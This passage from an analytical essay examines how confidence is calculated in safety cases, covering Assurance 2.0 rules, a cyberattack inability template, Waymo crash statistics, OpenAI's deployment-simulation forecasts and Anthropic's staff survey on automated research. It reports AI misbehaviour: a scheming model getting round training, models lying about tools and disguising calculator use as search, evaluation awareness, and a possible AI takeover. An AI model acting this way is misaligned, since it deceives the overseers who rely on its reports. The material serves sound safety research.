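Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules for combining such figures. The product rule multiplies the probabilities, which is correct if the components are independent, and gives 0.17 here. The sum-of-doubts rule adds the chances of each component being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed this total, so subtracting the total from 1 gives a lower bound on confidence. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, which gives a bound of −0.5. This is uninformative, so assessors record zero.

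How sure would the assessors need to be of each component to have 95% confidence in the whole? If all seven have the same probability p, the product rule requires

p^7 = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927.

The sum-of-doubts rule requires

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.9929.

Under both rules, each of the seven claims needs about 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence overall. Multiplying the confidences gives 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95, and adding seven doubts of 0.7% gives a total doubt of 4.9%. The rules agree because two claims with such small doubts are seldom both false, so allowing for that possibility makes little difference.

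An assessor who is 99.3% confident in each such claim expects to be wrong about one in 140. Probably no one could be that sure that executives would switch off a profitable model within a day. The fragment is also only a small part of a safety case. A case with 100 independent components would need about 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues expect that calculated confidence in a complete version could easily fall to zero, and they doubt that even 95% would be enough for a high-risk system.

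Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending either rule for general use. They found that both rules give very low confidence in the top claim of almost any argument, whatever its structure. A more thorough case can score worse, since every extra claim adds some doubt. They still consider both rules right for this example, because the developer needs every stage to work.

### Shared causes and second lines of support

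The seven components are not really independent. The same people may run the monitoring and the shutdown, on the same budget, and a company that cuts corners on one will probably cut corners on the other. This raises the chance that all seven hold, because the failures tend to fall together instead of being spread over many separate occasions. The table shows how much it matters:

| How the doubts are related | Overall confidence if each component is at 95% | Needed in each component for 95% overall |
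|---|---|---|
| No two can come true together | 65% | 99.3% |
| Independent | 70% | 99.3% |
| All come true together or not at all | 95% | 95% |

Most real cases lie between the last two rows. Suppose each component is at 95%, and there is a 4% chance that commercial pressure would make all seven fail at once. Otherwise, each holds independently with probability 0.95/0.96 ≈ 0.99, and overall confidence is 0.96 × 0.99^7, or about 89%. That is much higher than 70%, but it is correct only if the assessors already allowed for commercial pressure in each 95%. If they overlooked it, they should lower all seven figures.

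Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that the sum-of-doubts rule assumes independence. The rule gives a safe lower limit however the doubts are related, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it when claims are correlated.

A developer can also find a second source of support for a weak component. For example, it might look for novel attacks both in criminals' online chat groups and in reports shared by companies' security teams. If either source would be enough and the two fail independently, the claim is unsupported only when both fail, so the assessor multiplies the doubts. Two sources at 92% confidence each leave a doubt of 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, which is enough to reach 99.3%. Finding two fairly good sources for each component is much more realistic than finding one nearly perfect source.

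A shared cause of failure limits how much confidence two sources can give together. If there is a 2% chance that attackers know how to avoid both, confidence in detection can't exceed 98%, however good each source is otherwise. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by multiplying the combined confidence by their confidence that the two sources are different enough. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, but with 90% confidence that the two methods are adequately different and independent, the figure drops to just under 90%.

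That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which can't be right, since nobody should become less confident because a second method also found nothing wrong. The formula in effect gives the developer no credit at all if the methods turn out to overlap. If testing would still justify 95% in that case, the total is

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99.

The developer's remaining option is to make a weaker claim, as the British regulators did at Sizewell. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing "no unacceptable cyber risk" with a stated limit on the probability of harm above a stated size. An argument for a weaker claim can succeed despite some doubts that would defeat the original, but the developer then needs evidence for the limit.

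### Language models as a panel of experts

All these calculations need starting probabilities. The usual way to get them from experts is the Delphi method, in which panel members answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and access to recruit human experts, so they used copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instead.

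The 50 copies had 40 roles between them, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event over up to five rounds, and the process stopped early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to the copies whose answers had changed least between rounds, although steadiness may have little to do with accuracy.

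They tested the panel on 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and was better calibrated on these questions, even though the humans had sometimes made their forecasts months later, with more information. The copies also tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

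The panel then estimated the probability that each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template would hold up under investigation. Barrett and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times:

| Doubt about the template | Average estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have better training data than the testers | 73% | 4 |
| Harm from novel attacks outpaces monitoring | 71% | 6 |
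| Serious attack methods stay secret | 69% | 5 |
| Combined test scores miss real-world ability | 68% | 5 |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% | 6 |
| Testers under pressure choose tasks that suit the developer | 66% | 4 |
| Testers don't know all the ways others have enhanced models | 62% | 7 |
| A scheming model gets round the extra training | 19% | 5 |

If these figures are right, the template fails as it stands. The most likely doubt has a 73% chance of being justified, so the chance that at least one doubt is justified can't be lower than that. If the doubts were independent, it would be above 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers could remove or reduce most of the doubts with more work.

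The paper presents the small variation between runs as a benefit, because an outsider could repeat the procedure and get much the same answer. But consistent answers can still be wrong, like the readings of a thermometer that is always three degrees too high. The 50 "experts" are one model with one set of training data, so averaging their answers doesn't remove any mistake they share, and showing them each other's answers makes the answers converge whether or not they are right. The standard deviations in the table measure how much the average moved when the procedure was repeated, not how far it might be from the truth.

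The Metaculus test provides some evidence of calibration, but its questions, unlike the defeaters, had deadlines and definite answers. The defeater "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is almost certainly true because of the word "may", yet the panel gave it 69%. Seven of the eight estimates fall between 62% and 73%. This could reflect considered judgement about seven different problems, or a model's tendency to give similar, cautious estimates for any plausible concern.

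Researchers could check the panel's estimates by also giving it the opposite statements, such as "monitoring will keep up with harm from novel attacks". If it gave those 65% too, the phrasing would be affecting its estimates. Researchers could also include doubts from old safety cases whose outcomes they already know.

### Which doubts to investigate first

A developer can't investigate every doubt at once. Barrett and colleagues would start with those that challenge a step of reasoning, because such a doubt can bring down the argument whatever the evidence. Next come doubts that would force the biggest changes to the system or the argument, so that the team doesn't waste work on parts it may have to replace. They rank the rest by a score:

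(probability that the doubt is justified + gain in confidence if it is not) / effort to find out.

The team can give each of the three quantities a weight. Barrett and colleagues set all the weights to 1 and compared two doubts about the seven-day response. D1 is that past novel attacks went undetected for many weeks, and D2 is that executives under pressure would ignore the shutdown procedure. Dismissing D1 would raise confidence in the fragment from 0.17 to 0.25, and dismissing D2 would raise it to 0.20. With their illustrative values for probability and effort, the scores are

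D1: (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38,

D2: (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85.

So the team should investigate D1 first, which is sensible because D1 is more likely to be justified, matters more and takes less effort to check. The formula would be less reliable if the two doubts were more closely matched, because the gain in confidence barely affects the score. Leaving it out gives scores of 1.25 and 0.81. A doubt that was 90% likely to be justified and took an effort of 0.5 to check would score 1.8, higher than both, even if it had no effect on confidence.

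Barrett and colleagues warn that the weights will affect the result, and suggest that a team short of staff may care more about effort. But the weight on effort divides every score by the same number, so it cannot change the order of the doubts. A better starting point would be to multiply the probability by the damage the doubt would do, then divide by effort.

If the team can't resolve D1, Assurance 2.0 allows them to accept it as a residual doubt, but only after judging how likely an undetected novel attack is and how much harm it would do. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee such attacks well enough to make that judgement. Barrett and colleagues expect the same problem wherever developers use monitoring to deal with unknown dangers. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, with developers arguing that people could withstand and recover from an attack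 even if they could not predict it.

### Inability arguments after 2024

Barrett and colleagues assumed that the models of the time were weak enough for an inability argument to be adequate, and expected developers to need other arguments as models improved. The strongest models are now too capable for an inability argument about cyberattacks. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests.

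The template requires the developer to show that the model could not help with a cyberattack even without safeguards. A break-in during a test doesn't measure how much a model would help a beginner, but if an agent can get into a real company's systems by itself, the person who starts it doesn't need an apprentice's skills. Goemans and colleagues had already warned that an attacker could turn a model into an agent more capable than the attacker. A developer whose model can break in by itself can no longer make the template's central claim, although the developer of a much weaker model still might.

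Developers still use inability arguments for other dangers, such as scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to examine Google DeepMind's case. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, searched for counterclaims, and assessed how much the test results could support.

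Developers of the strongest models now have to argue that their safeguards will stop people from misusing the models' ability to aid cyberattacks. The template's plan to watch for attacks and shut the model down covered only novel attacks. A similar plan now has to cover conventional attacks as well, so the argument depends much more on the part where the seven components each needed 99.3%.

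## Measured failure rates for driverless cars and chatbots

Barrett and colleagues had to invent or elicit every probability in the cyberattack argument, because nobody has counted novel AI-assisted attacks and recorded how they ended. Driverless cars and chatbots fail much more often and in more ordinary ways, such as hitting another car or making up a fact. A company that runs millions of trips or conversations can count these failures, divide by the amount of use, and put the measured rate into its safety case.

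### How far a car must drive to show that it is safe

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Their report for the American research organisation RAND is best known for the answer of 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, gives the inputs: a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 95% confidence, and no deaths during the test. The rule of three for clean test records produces the same figure:

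3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and after two deaths, about 578 million.

Showing that the cars are slightly better than people takes much longer. RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Over that distance, one would expect about 55 deaths with human drivers and 44 with a fleet that is 20% safer. Chance alone typically moves the second number by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just convincing. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticizes RAND and others for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This inaccuracy matters very little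 with 44 deaths, though it matters a good deal with three.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release. *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, by Philip Koopman, an engineer and frequent critic of the industry, made a similar point about Waymo, the largest American operator. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and Koopman expected that at that pace it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo has since grown quickly, and by the middle of 2026 it had driven roughly the distance RAND had calculated. But it did so by carrying passengers, so the evidence arrived years after the first decisions to release the cars.

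### What Waymo's record establishes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It publishes the number of crashes it has avoided compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, and those differences imply approximately these counts:

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
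| Crash in which any airbag opens | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Even the first row, based on three crashes, is compatible only with a reduction of about 85% to 99%. The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injuries in collisions at intersections, but only 48% fewer in rear-end collisions.

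The latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's own researchers wrote it, and the company applies the same methods to the newer data. The main outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. It found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, very close to Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

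The 68% reduction is less certain because it depends on guessing which crashes a human driver would have reported. The study covered 2021 to 2024, when companies had to report even minor scrapes, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS researchers read 736 crash reports involving several companies and judged that people would probably have reported 22% of the crashes. The calculation for Waymo uses 64 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 200. If the researchers had used a stricter standard and counted twice as many, the reduction would have been 36%.

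Researchers cannot calculate crash rates per mile for Waymo's competitors. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), note that American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo has released its mileage to researchers. Without mileage, researchers can compare only the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files reports. That comparison can show that a smaller share of a company's crashes happen at intersections, but the company could still have a high crash rate.

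### Why 271 million miles do not settle the question of deaths

Waymo makes no claim about its death rate, although it has driven more miles than the rule of three would seem to require. Scanlon and colleagues give the US rate for 2024 as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate the rule requires 250 million miles without a death. Waymo doesn't report deaths as a separate category, and says it has not driven enough in its areas for a statistical test.

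Its caution is justified because, at the national rate, human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over Waymo's distance. If the record contained a single death, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a 16% chance of causing one death or none, more than the 5% the test allows. The national rate is also a poor comparison for a service that drives mostly on city streets. Waymo advises against using it because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

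With so few expected deaths, the result can depend on which ones count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. This is sensible when there are hundreds of crashes, since human drivers also get hit through no fault of their own, but one disputed case matters much more when only three deaths are expected.

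The 95% reduction in serious crashes could stand in for the missing figure if whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths. There is good reason to expect this to some extent, because driverless cars avoid drunk driving, texting at the wheel and speeding. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, people had caused all of these crashes, so the reconstructions can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

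*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo's June 2026 recall followed several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. The crash table is a poor guide to this hazard because it covers only surface streets, as Waymo has few freeway miles so far, and because a car that enters a construction site without hitting anyone doesn't add to the injury count.

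### Waymo's safety case and UL 4600

For this reason Waymo does not use its crash record as its main argument for release. It says that the record can show a benefit, but that its safety case has to establish that each version of the system is "safe enough" before that version goes on the road. The safety case's top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". To support it, Waymo divides up the hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and checks each new version against them. The checks cover the vehicle, how it drives and how the company operates the service. They include a comparison with an idealised human driver who is sober and always watching the road.

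Crash data enter the argument afterwards. If versions that passed the checks rarely crash, that supports the warrant that passing the checks is a good sign. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes much the same loop, in which monitoring after release shows whether a car meets the standards used to approve it. The hospital with three earlier drafting tools lacked this kind of backing. Many different versions of the software drove the 271.3 million miles, so strictly speaking the miles are weak evidence about a version released this week. They are stronger evidence about the process that approved it, provided that the process has not changed much.

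Waymo's crash record is weaker evidence of safety when its cars move into new conditions. Waymo expects the record to build confidence that the process will produce similar results in new areas, but none of the cities in its data gets much snow. A good record in Phoenix is little evidence that the acceptance criteria for ice are strict enough. Waymo's public description doesn't include the criteria, so outsiders can check the crash rates but not the reasoning Waymo used before deployment.

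UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, also requires a safety case. Koopman led the drafting. Developers must make their own argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, work through long lists of often-forgotten hazards, and get an independent assessment of the result. The standard sets no minimum number of test miles and no maximum crash rate.

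Developers also have to attach measurements to the claims in the argument and keep collecting them after release. The standard calls these safety performance indicators, and they are more useful than a crash count for a hazard like the construction sites. If one claim is that the car never enters a closed road, the indicator is the number of times it does. A single entry contradicts the claim even if nobody is hurt, and the developer has to fix the car or revise the argument. But an indicator can't detect a hazard that no claim in the safety case covers.

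### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer may have good reasons to trust a car before it has driven many miles, such as an analysis of its design or a separate braking system. RAND's calculation leaves these reasons out. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include them, but it requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly any expert can justify.

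Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of a prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the assessor might state only a certain confidence that the failure rate is below a certain figure. Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after testing, and reports that level of confidence.

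Suppose the claim is that a car is no deadlier than a human driver, with a death rate of at most p = 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before any driving, the assessor is 90% confident that the car's rate is no more than a tenth of p. The car then drives n miles without a death. The worst case has two parts:

- The 90% sits at exactly a tenth of p, since that is the most dangerous car that fits the assessor's belief. Its chance of a clean record is about e^(−0.1np).
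- The other 10% sits just above p, since a car that only just fails the claim is the hardest to expose by driving it. Its chance of a clean record is about e^(−np).

Bayes' rule then gives the confidence that the claim is true:

0.9e^(−0.1np) / (0.9e^(−0.1np) + 0.1e^(−np)).

Setting this to 0.95 gives e^(0.9np) = 19/9, so np ≈ 0.83 and n ≈ 76 million miles. That is little more than a quarter of RAND's distance. The answer depends heavily on the starting belief:

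| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The 50% row requires more driving than RAND did, partly because "95%" means different things in the two calculations. In RAND's, it means that a car deadlier than a human driver would have had at most a 5% chance of driving the required distance without a fatality. In the Bayesian calculation, it is the probability that the car is as safe as claimed.

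*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. It can, but in the last row, an assessor who starts at 95% doesn't need to drive the car at all, so the whole argument depends on whatever justified the 95%. The method is conservative about the beliefs an assessor leaves out, but it assumes the stated belief is correct, so its answer will be overconfident if the assessor is.

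The worst case becomes more pessimistic once a failure occurs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to records with failures. Earlier versions didn't allow them because engineers had designed those versions for systems such as nuclear protection, where any failure is serious. Suppose the car with the 90% prior has one death in 271.3 million miles. If the prior allows a car that never kills anyone, the worst case assigns the whole 90% to that possibility. The death rules it out, so confidence drops to zero. The assessor therefore also has to state the lowest death rate the car could have, and it must be above zero.

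With a lower limit of a hundredth of the human rate, confidence after the death is about 63%, whereas no deaths over the same distance would have given 99%. It is odd for confidence to fall from the original 90% after one death in a distance where human drivers would have had about three. It falls because a car a hundred times safer than human drivers would hardly ever have had a death over that distance, so in the worst case the death is evidence of a dangerous car. If the 90% had been placed at a tenth of the human rate, the same record would have raised confidence to 93%. An assessor who gets a result as low as 63% should probably try to justify a more detailed prior.

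### Replaying old conversations with a new chatbot

Chatbot developers can collect evidence faster than car companies because they can test an unreleased model on past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the existing model's last reply from each, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then grades the new replies. If 20 in 100,000 contain hateful content, the forecast rate after release is also about 20 in 100,000.

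OpenAI applied this method to several models in its GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It forecast the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour and compared them with the rates it measured once the models were in use. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The method also largely avoids evaluation awareness, because the new model sees real requests and seems unable to tell the replay from ordinary use.

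The accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives the individual forecasts for GPT-5.4. Some of them, per 100,000 replies, are:

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
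| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Across all 20 behaviours, five forecasts were too low by more than a factor of two, while the largest overestimate was by a factor of about 1.5. For a safety case, these underestimates matter more than the median error because they make a model look safer than it is. Multiplying every forecast by four would have put 19 of the 20 at or above the measured rate. That would be a reasonable margin to start with, although it is based on a single release.

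Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with the simpler assumption that the new model would behave exactly like the previous one. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better overall on the measure they had chosen in advance. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was closer for 8. Developers most want to know about these behaviours, but they can't identify them until the model has been released.

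A better argument for the method is that it outperformed OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Of 13 large changes in the rate of prohibited content, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12, while the difficult prompts predicted 7. This makes simulation more useful for setting priorities before a release.

OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but the researchers filed only the first set before the model's release, on 6 March 2026. They then improved their method and filed a new set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to them. They later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison, and both corrections made simulation look worse. To their credit, they published this history, and few safety arguments can be checked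 so closely.

They trace most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the real product, such as how web searches worked. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. A remaining weakness is that the same grading model labels the replies before and after release. If it misses some kind of harmful answer, it will miss it both times, and the forecast will still look accurate. The factor of 1.5 therefore measures how well the method predicts the grader's count, which may differ from the true number of harmful replies.

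### Behaviour too rare to appear in a sample

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. This limit is high for a popular product, since a behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day in a product that handles a billion messages a day. The chatbot company that wants to claim fewer than one harmful answer in a million would need to measure a rate five times lower than the limit.

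The lowest detectable rate is higher still for behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Williams and colleagues put it at about one in 35,000 for a sample of 700,000 replies. At that rate the behaviour would appear about 20 times in the sample, and they assume that their automated search finds anything that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is a single case, in which the search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this case is weak evidence that the search would find rarer behaviours.

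*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, tries to estimate failure rates too low to measure from the available conversations, without collecting more. A query can be dangerous even if the model has answered it safely, because each query has an "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. When that behaviour is producing a specific piece of text, researchers can calculate the probability from the model without waiting for the text to appear.

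Researchers can then use the most dangerous queries in the sample to estimate the risk in a much larger one. As a sample grows, its most extreme member becomes more extreme in a fairly regular way. Hydrologists use the same regularity to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Here, each time the number of queries grows by a constant factor, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a query produces the harmful output) moves closer to zero by a constant proportion. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the worst of 10,000 has one in 10,000 (10^−4). A hundredfold increase in queries has reduced the size of the exponent by a third. In a million queries it should fall by another third, to about −2.7, or a probability of about one in 460. In 100 million queries, the worst one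 should have a probability of about one in 60.

A developer could test 10,000 queries, see no failures, and still forecast failures after release. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemistry. They also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while the model is in use, as a sign of how much longer it can run at low risk.

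The extrapolation works only if the worst queries in the sample are milder versions of the worst ones to come. If the real danger comes from a kind of request absent from the sample, the curve won't predict it. The forecasts also lack uncertainty estimates, which Jones and colleagues list as future work. They could serve as a warning in a safety case, but showing that a behaviour is rare enough would require those estimates.

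### Attackers, new uses and changed models

Both chatbot methods assume that future requests will resemble past ones. OpenAI's sample leaves out business customers, programmers who use its models through their own software, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and everyone who has opted out of sharing data. Someone planning a crime has a reason to choose a temporary chat, so the sample may underrepresent the people a safety case needs to cover.

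Outsiders have even less data. Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is surprisingly low for such old data. An outside reviewer could use the method with public data to check whether a company's published rates are roughly plausible.

Deliberate attackers are a harder problem than missing data because they react to the model. The replayed conversations contain attacks that people wrote for the old model, and the new one answers only once, so an attacker can't see the reply and try something else. Repeated attempts can also succeed even when the average failure rate is low. If a forbidden answer appears on average once in 200,000 independent attempts, a program that makes 200,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. OpenAI therefore presents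 simulation as an addition to tests by hired attackers, not as a replacement for them. Driverless cars mostly avoid the problem of deliberate attacks, since other road users seldom try to make them crash.

A more capable model also changes what people ask for. The forecasts held up across the GPT-5 series, where each model was a modest step from the last, but Williams and colleagues warn against relying on them for a large jump in capability. The problem is worst for agents, which edit files and send requests over a network, because developers can't safely let an untested agent repeat such actions on live systems.

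OpenAI addressed this by having a second model simulate the files and websites. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. At first, a third model asked to pick the real session out of a pair picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator could consult the original session, the code, and records of past tool use. That is good evidence that the simulation is realistic for coding sessions like those the staff already ran. The simulator has less to copy when an agent does something its predecessor never tried, which is also when a developer most needs the test.

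Even a realistic replay will probably miss a harm whose rate is below the detection floor. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Under the rule of three, supporting an upper limit of one in ten million would take 30 million conversations with no observed failures. Even then, a grader that sees only the replies could miss a catastrophe that happened outside the conversation.

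## Anthropic's staff survey on automated research

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge the danger of a model doing the work of a whole research laboratory, and it relied mainly on the opinions of 16 of its own staff. Replaying old conversations can't show what would happen if a model did that work, and there are no past disasters of that kind to count.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats automated research as one of four catastrophic risks. If AI could do most of the work of advancing a field such as energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself, progress might become so fast that one country gained an overwhelming lead, or that a model with dangerous goals used new technology to take control. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, as "very low". It gave no probability and wrote that it had no consensus on one. It considered effects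 on this scale at least plausible once AI could automate nearly everything that researchers do. The rating therefore depended on showing that Opus 4.6 was not close to that point.

### From the survey to "very low"

In Toulmin's terms, the argument runs roughly as follows:

- Claim: the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low.
  - Warrant: a model that can't fully automate research can't speed it up enough to cause a catastrophe.
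  - Subclaim: Opus 4.6 is not able, or nearly able, to fully automate research in any key field.
    - Warrant: AI will automate AI research before other key fields, a model that could do that could also replace an entry-level AI researcher, and Anthropic's staff can tell whether Opus 4.6 could.
    - Evidence: none of 16 technical staff thought that Opus 4.6 was likely to become such a replacement within three months, even with better tools.

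Anthropic states parts of both warrants but argues for neither. It first says the subclaim is enough to consider the risk "low", then rates the risk "very low" on the same grounds.

The survey mattered so much because the tests had stopped being useful. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. The test's designer had chosen that threshold by judgement, so passing it doesn't prove that the model can do the job, but Anthropic could no longer use the test to show that it can't. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought, with "low confidence", that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

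The staff's comments were more informative than their votes. They said that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task on its own and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic could check the first claim by giving the model some week-long tasks. Respondents also estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. A typical respondent therefore thought the model doubled their output, which doesn't suggest that it was far from being useful in research.

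### The question and the follow-up messages

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw the questions and published the details in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

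Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly to ask what they had meant, and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It disclosed this in the model's *System Card* (2026), but the risk report's summary of the survey says only that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them with the others.

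Anthropic's explanation may well be right. But if nearly a third of the respondents misunderstood the most important question, the question was badly worded, and some of the other eleven may have misunderstood it too. Anthropic had no reason to check their understanding, because their answers counted as safe.

Following up on only one kind of answer biases the result even without any pressure. Suppose one respondent in four would switch sides when questioned, whichever answer they had given. Questioning only the five would reduce the expected count from five to 3.75. Questioning all 16 would also add an expected 2.75 from the other eleven, for a total of 6.5. METR saw no sign that the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it received only summaries of them.

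### Why "under 50%" cannot support "very low"

Anthropic would get the same unanimous result whether all 16 respondents put the chance at 1% or at 40%, because each of them would choose "unlikely" either way. Surveying 1,600 people instead of 16 would not have helped, because the average of any number of estimates below 50% can be anything below 50%.

Agreement among the 16 respondents doesn't necessarily lower the figure, because they were all estimating the chance of the same event. If 16 people each estimate a 40% chance of rain, their agreement doesn't make rain nearly impossible. Multiplying the chances together would be appropriate for 16 separate events, such as coin tosses, which all come up heads only once in 65,536 tries.

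With the missing answer left open, the average could even be slightly above 50%:

(15 × 0.5 + 1) / 16 ≈ 0.53.

The first round of answers also sets a lower limit, which the final result does not. If the five people who did not choose "unlikely" each meant at least 50%, the average was at least

(5 × 0.5 + 11 × 0) / 16 ≈ 0.16,

even if the other eleven thought it impossible.

A model that can replace an entry-level researcher would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, so the risk of one is lower than these figures. If a catastrophe requires full automation, and full automation requires a model at least as good as an entry-level researcher, then

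P(catastrophe) = P(replacement) × P(full automation, given replacement) × P(catastrophe, given full automation).

If the first probability is 0.4, which is consistent with the survey, the risk is 0.4% when the other two are 0.1 each and 10%, which is not very low, when they are 0.5 each. The survey did not cover the second and third probabilities, and Anthropic gave no figures for them. If the survey had offered "under 1%" as an answer and every respondent had correctly chosen it, the risk would have been below 0.25% even with the other two probabilities at 0.5 each.

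### METR's verdict

METR graded five claims from Anthropic's report on the quality of the reasoning and on whether it agreed with them:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not able, or very nearly able, to fully automate research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
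| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
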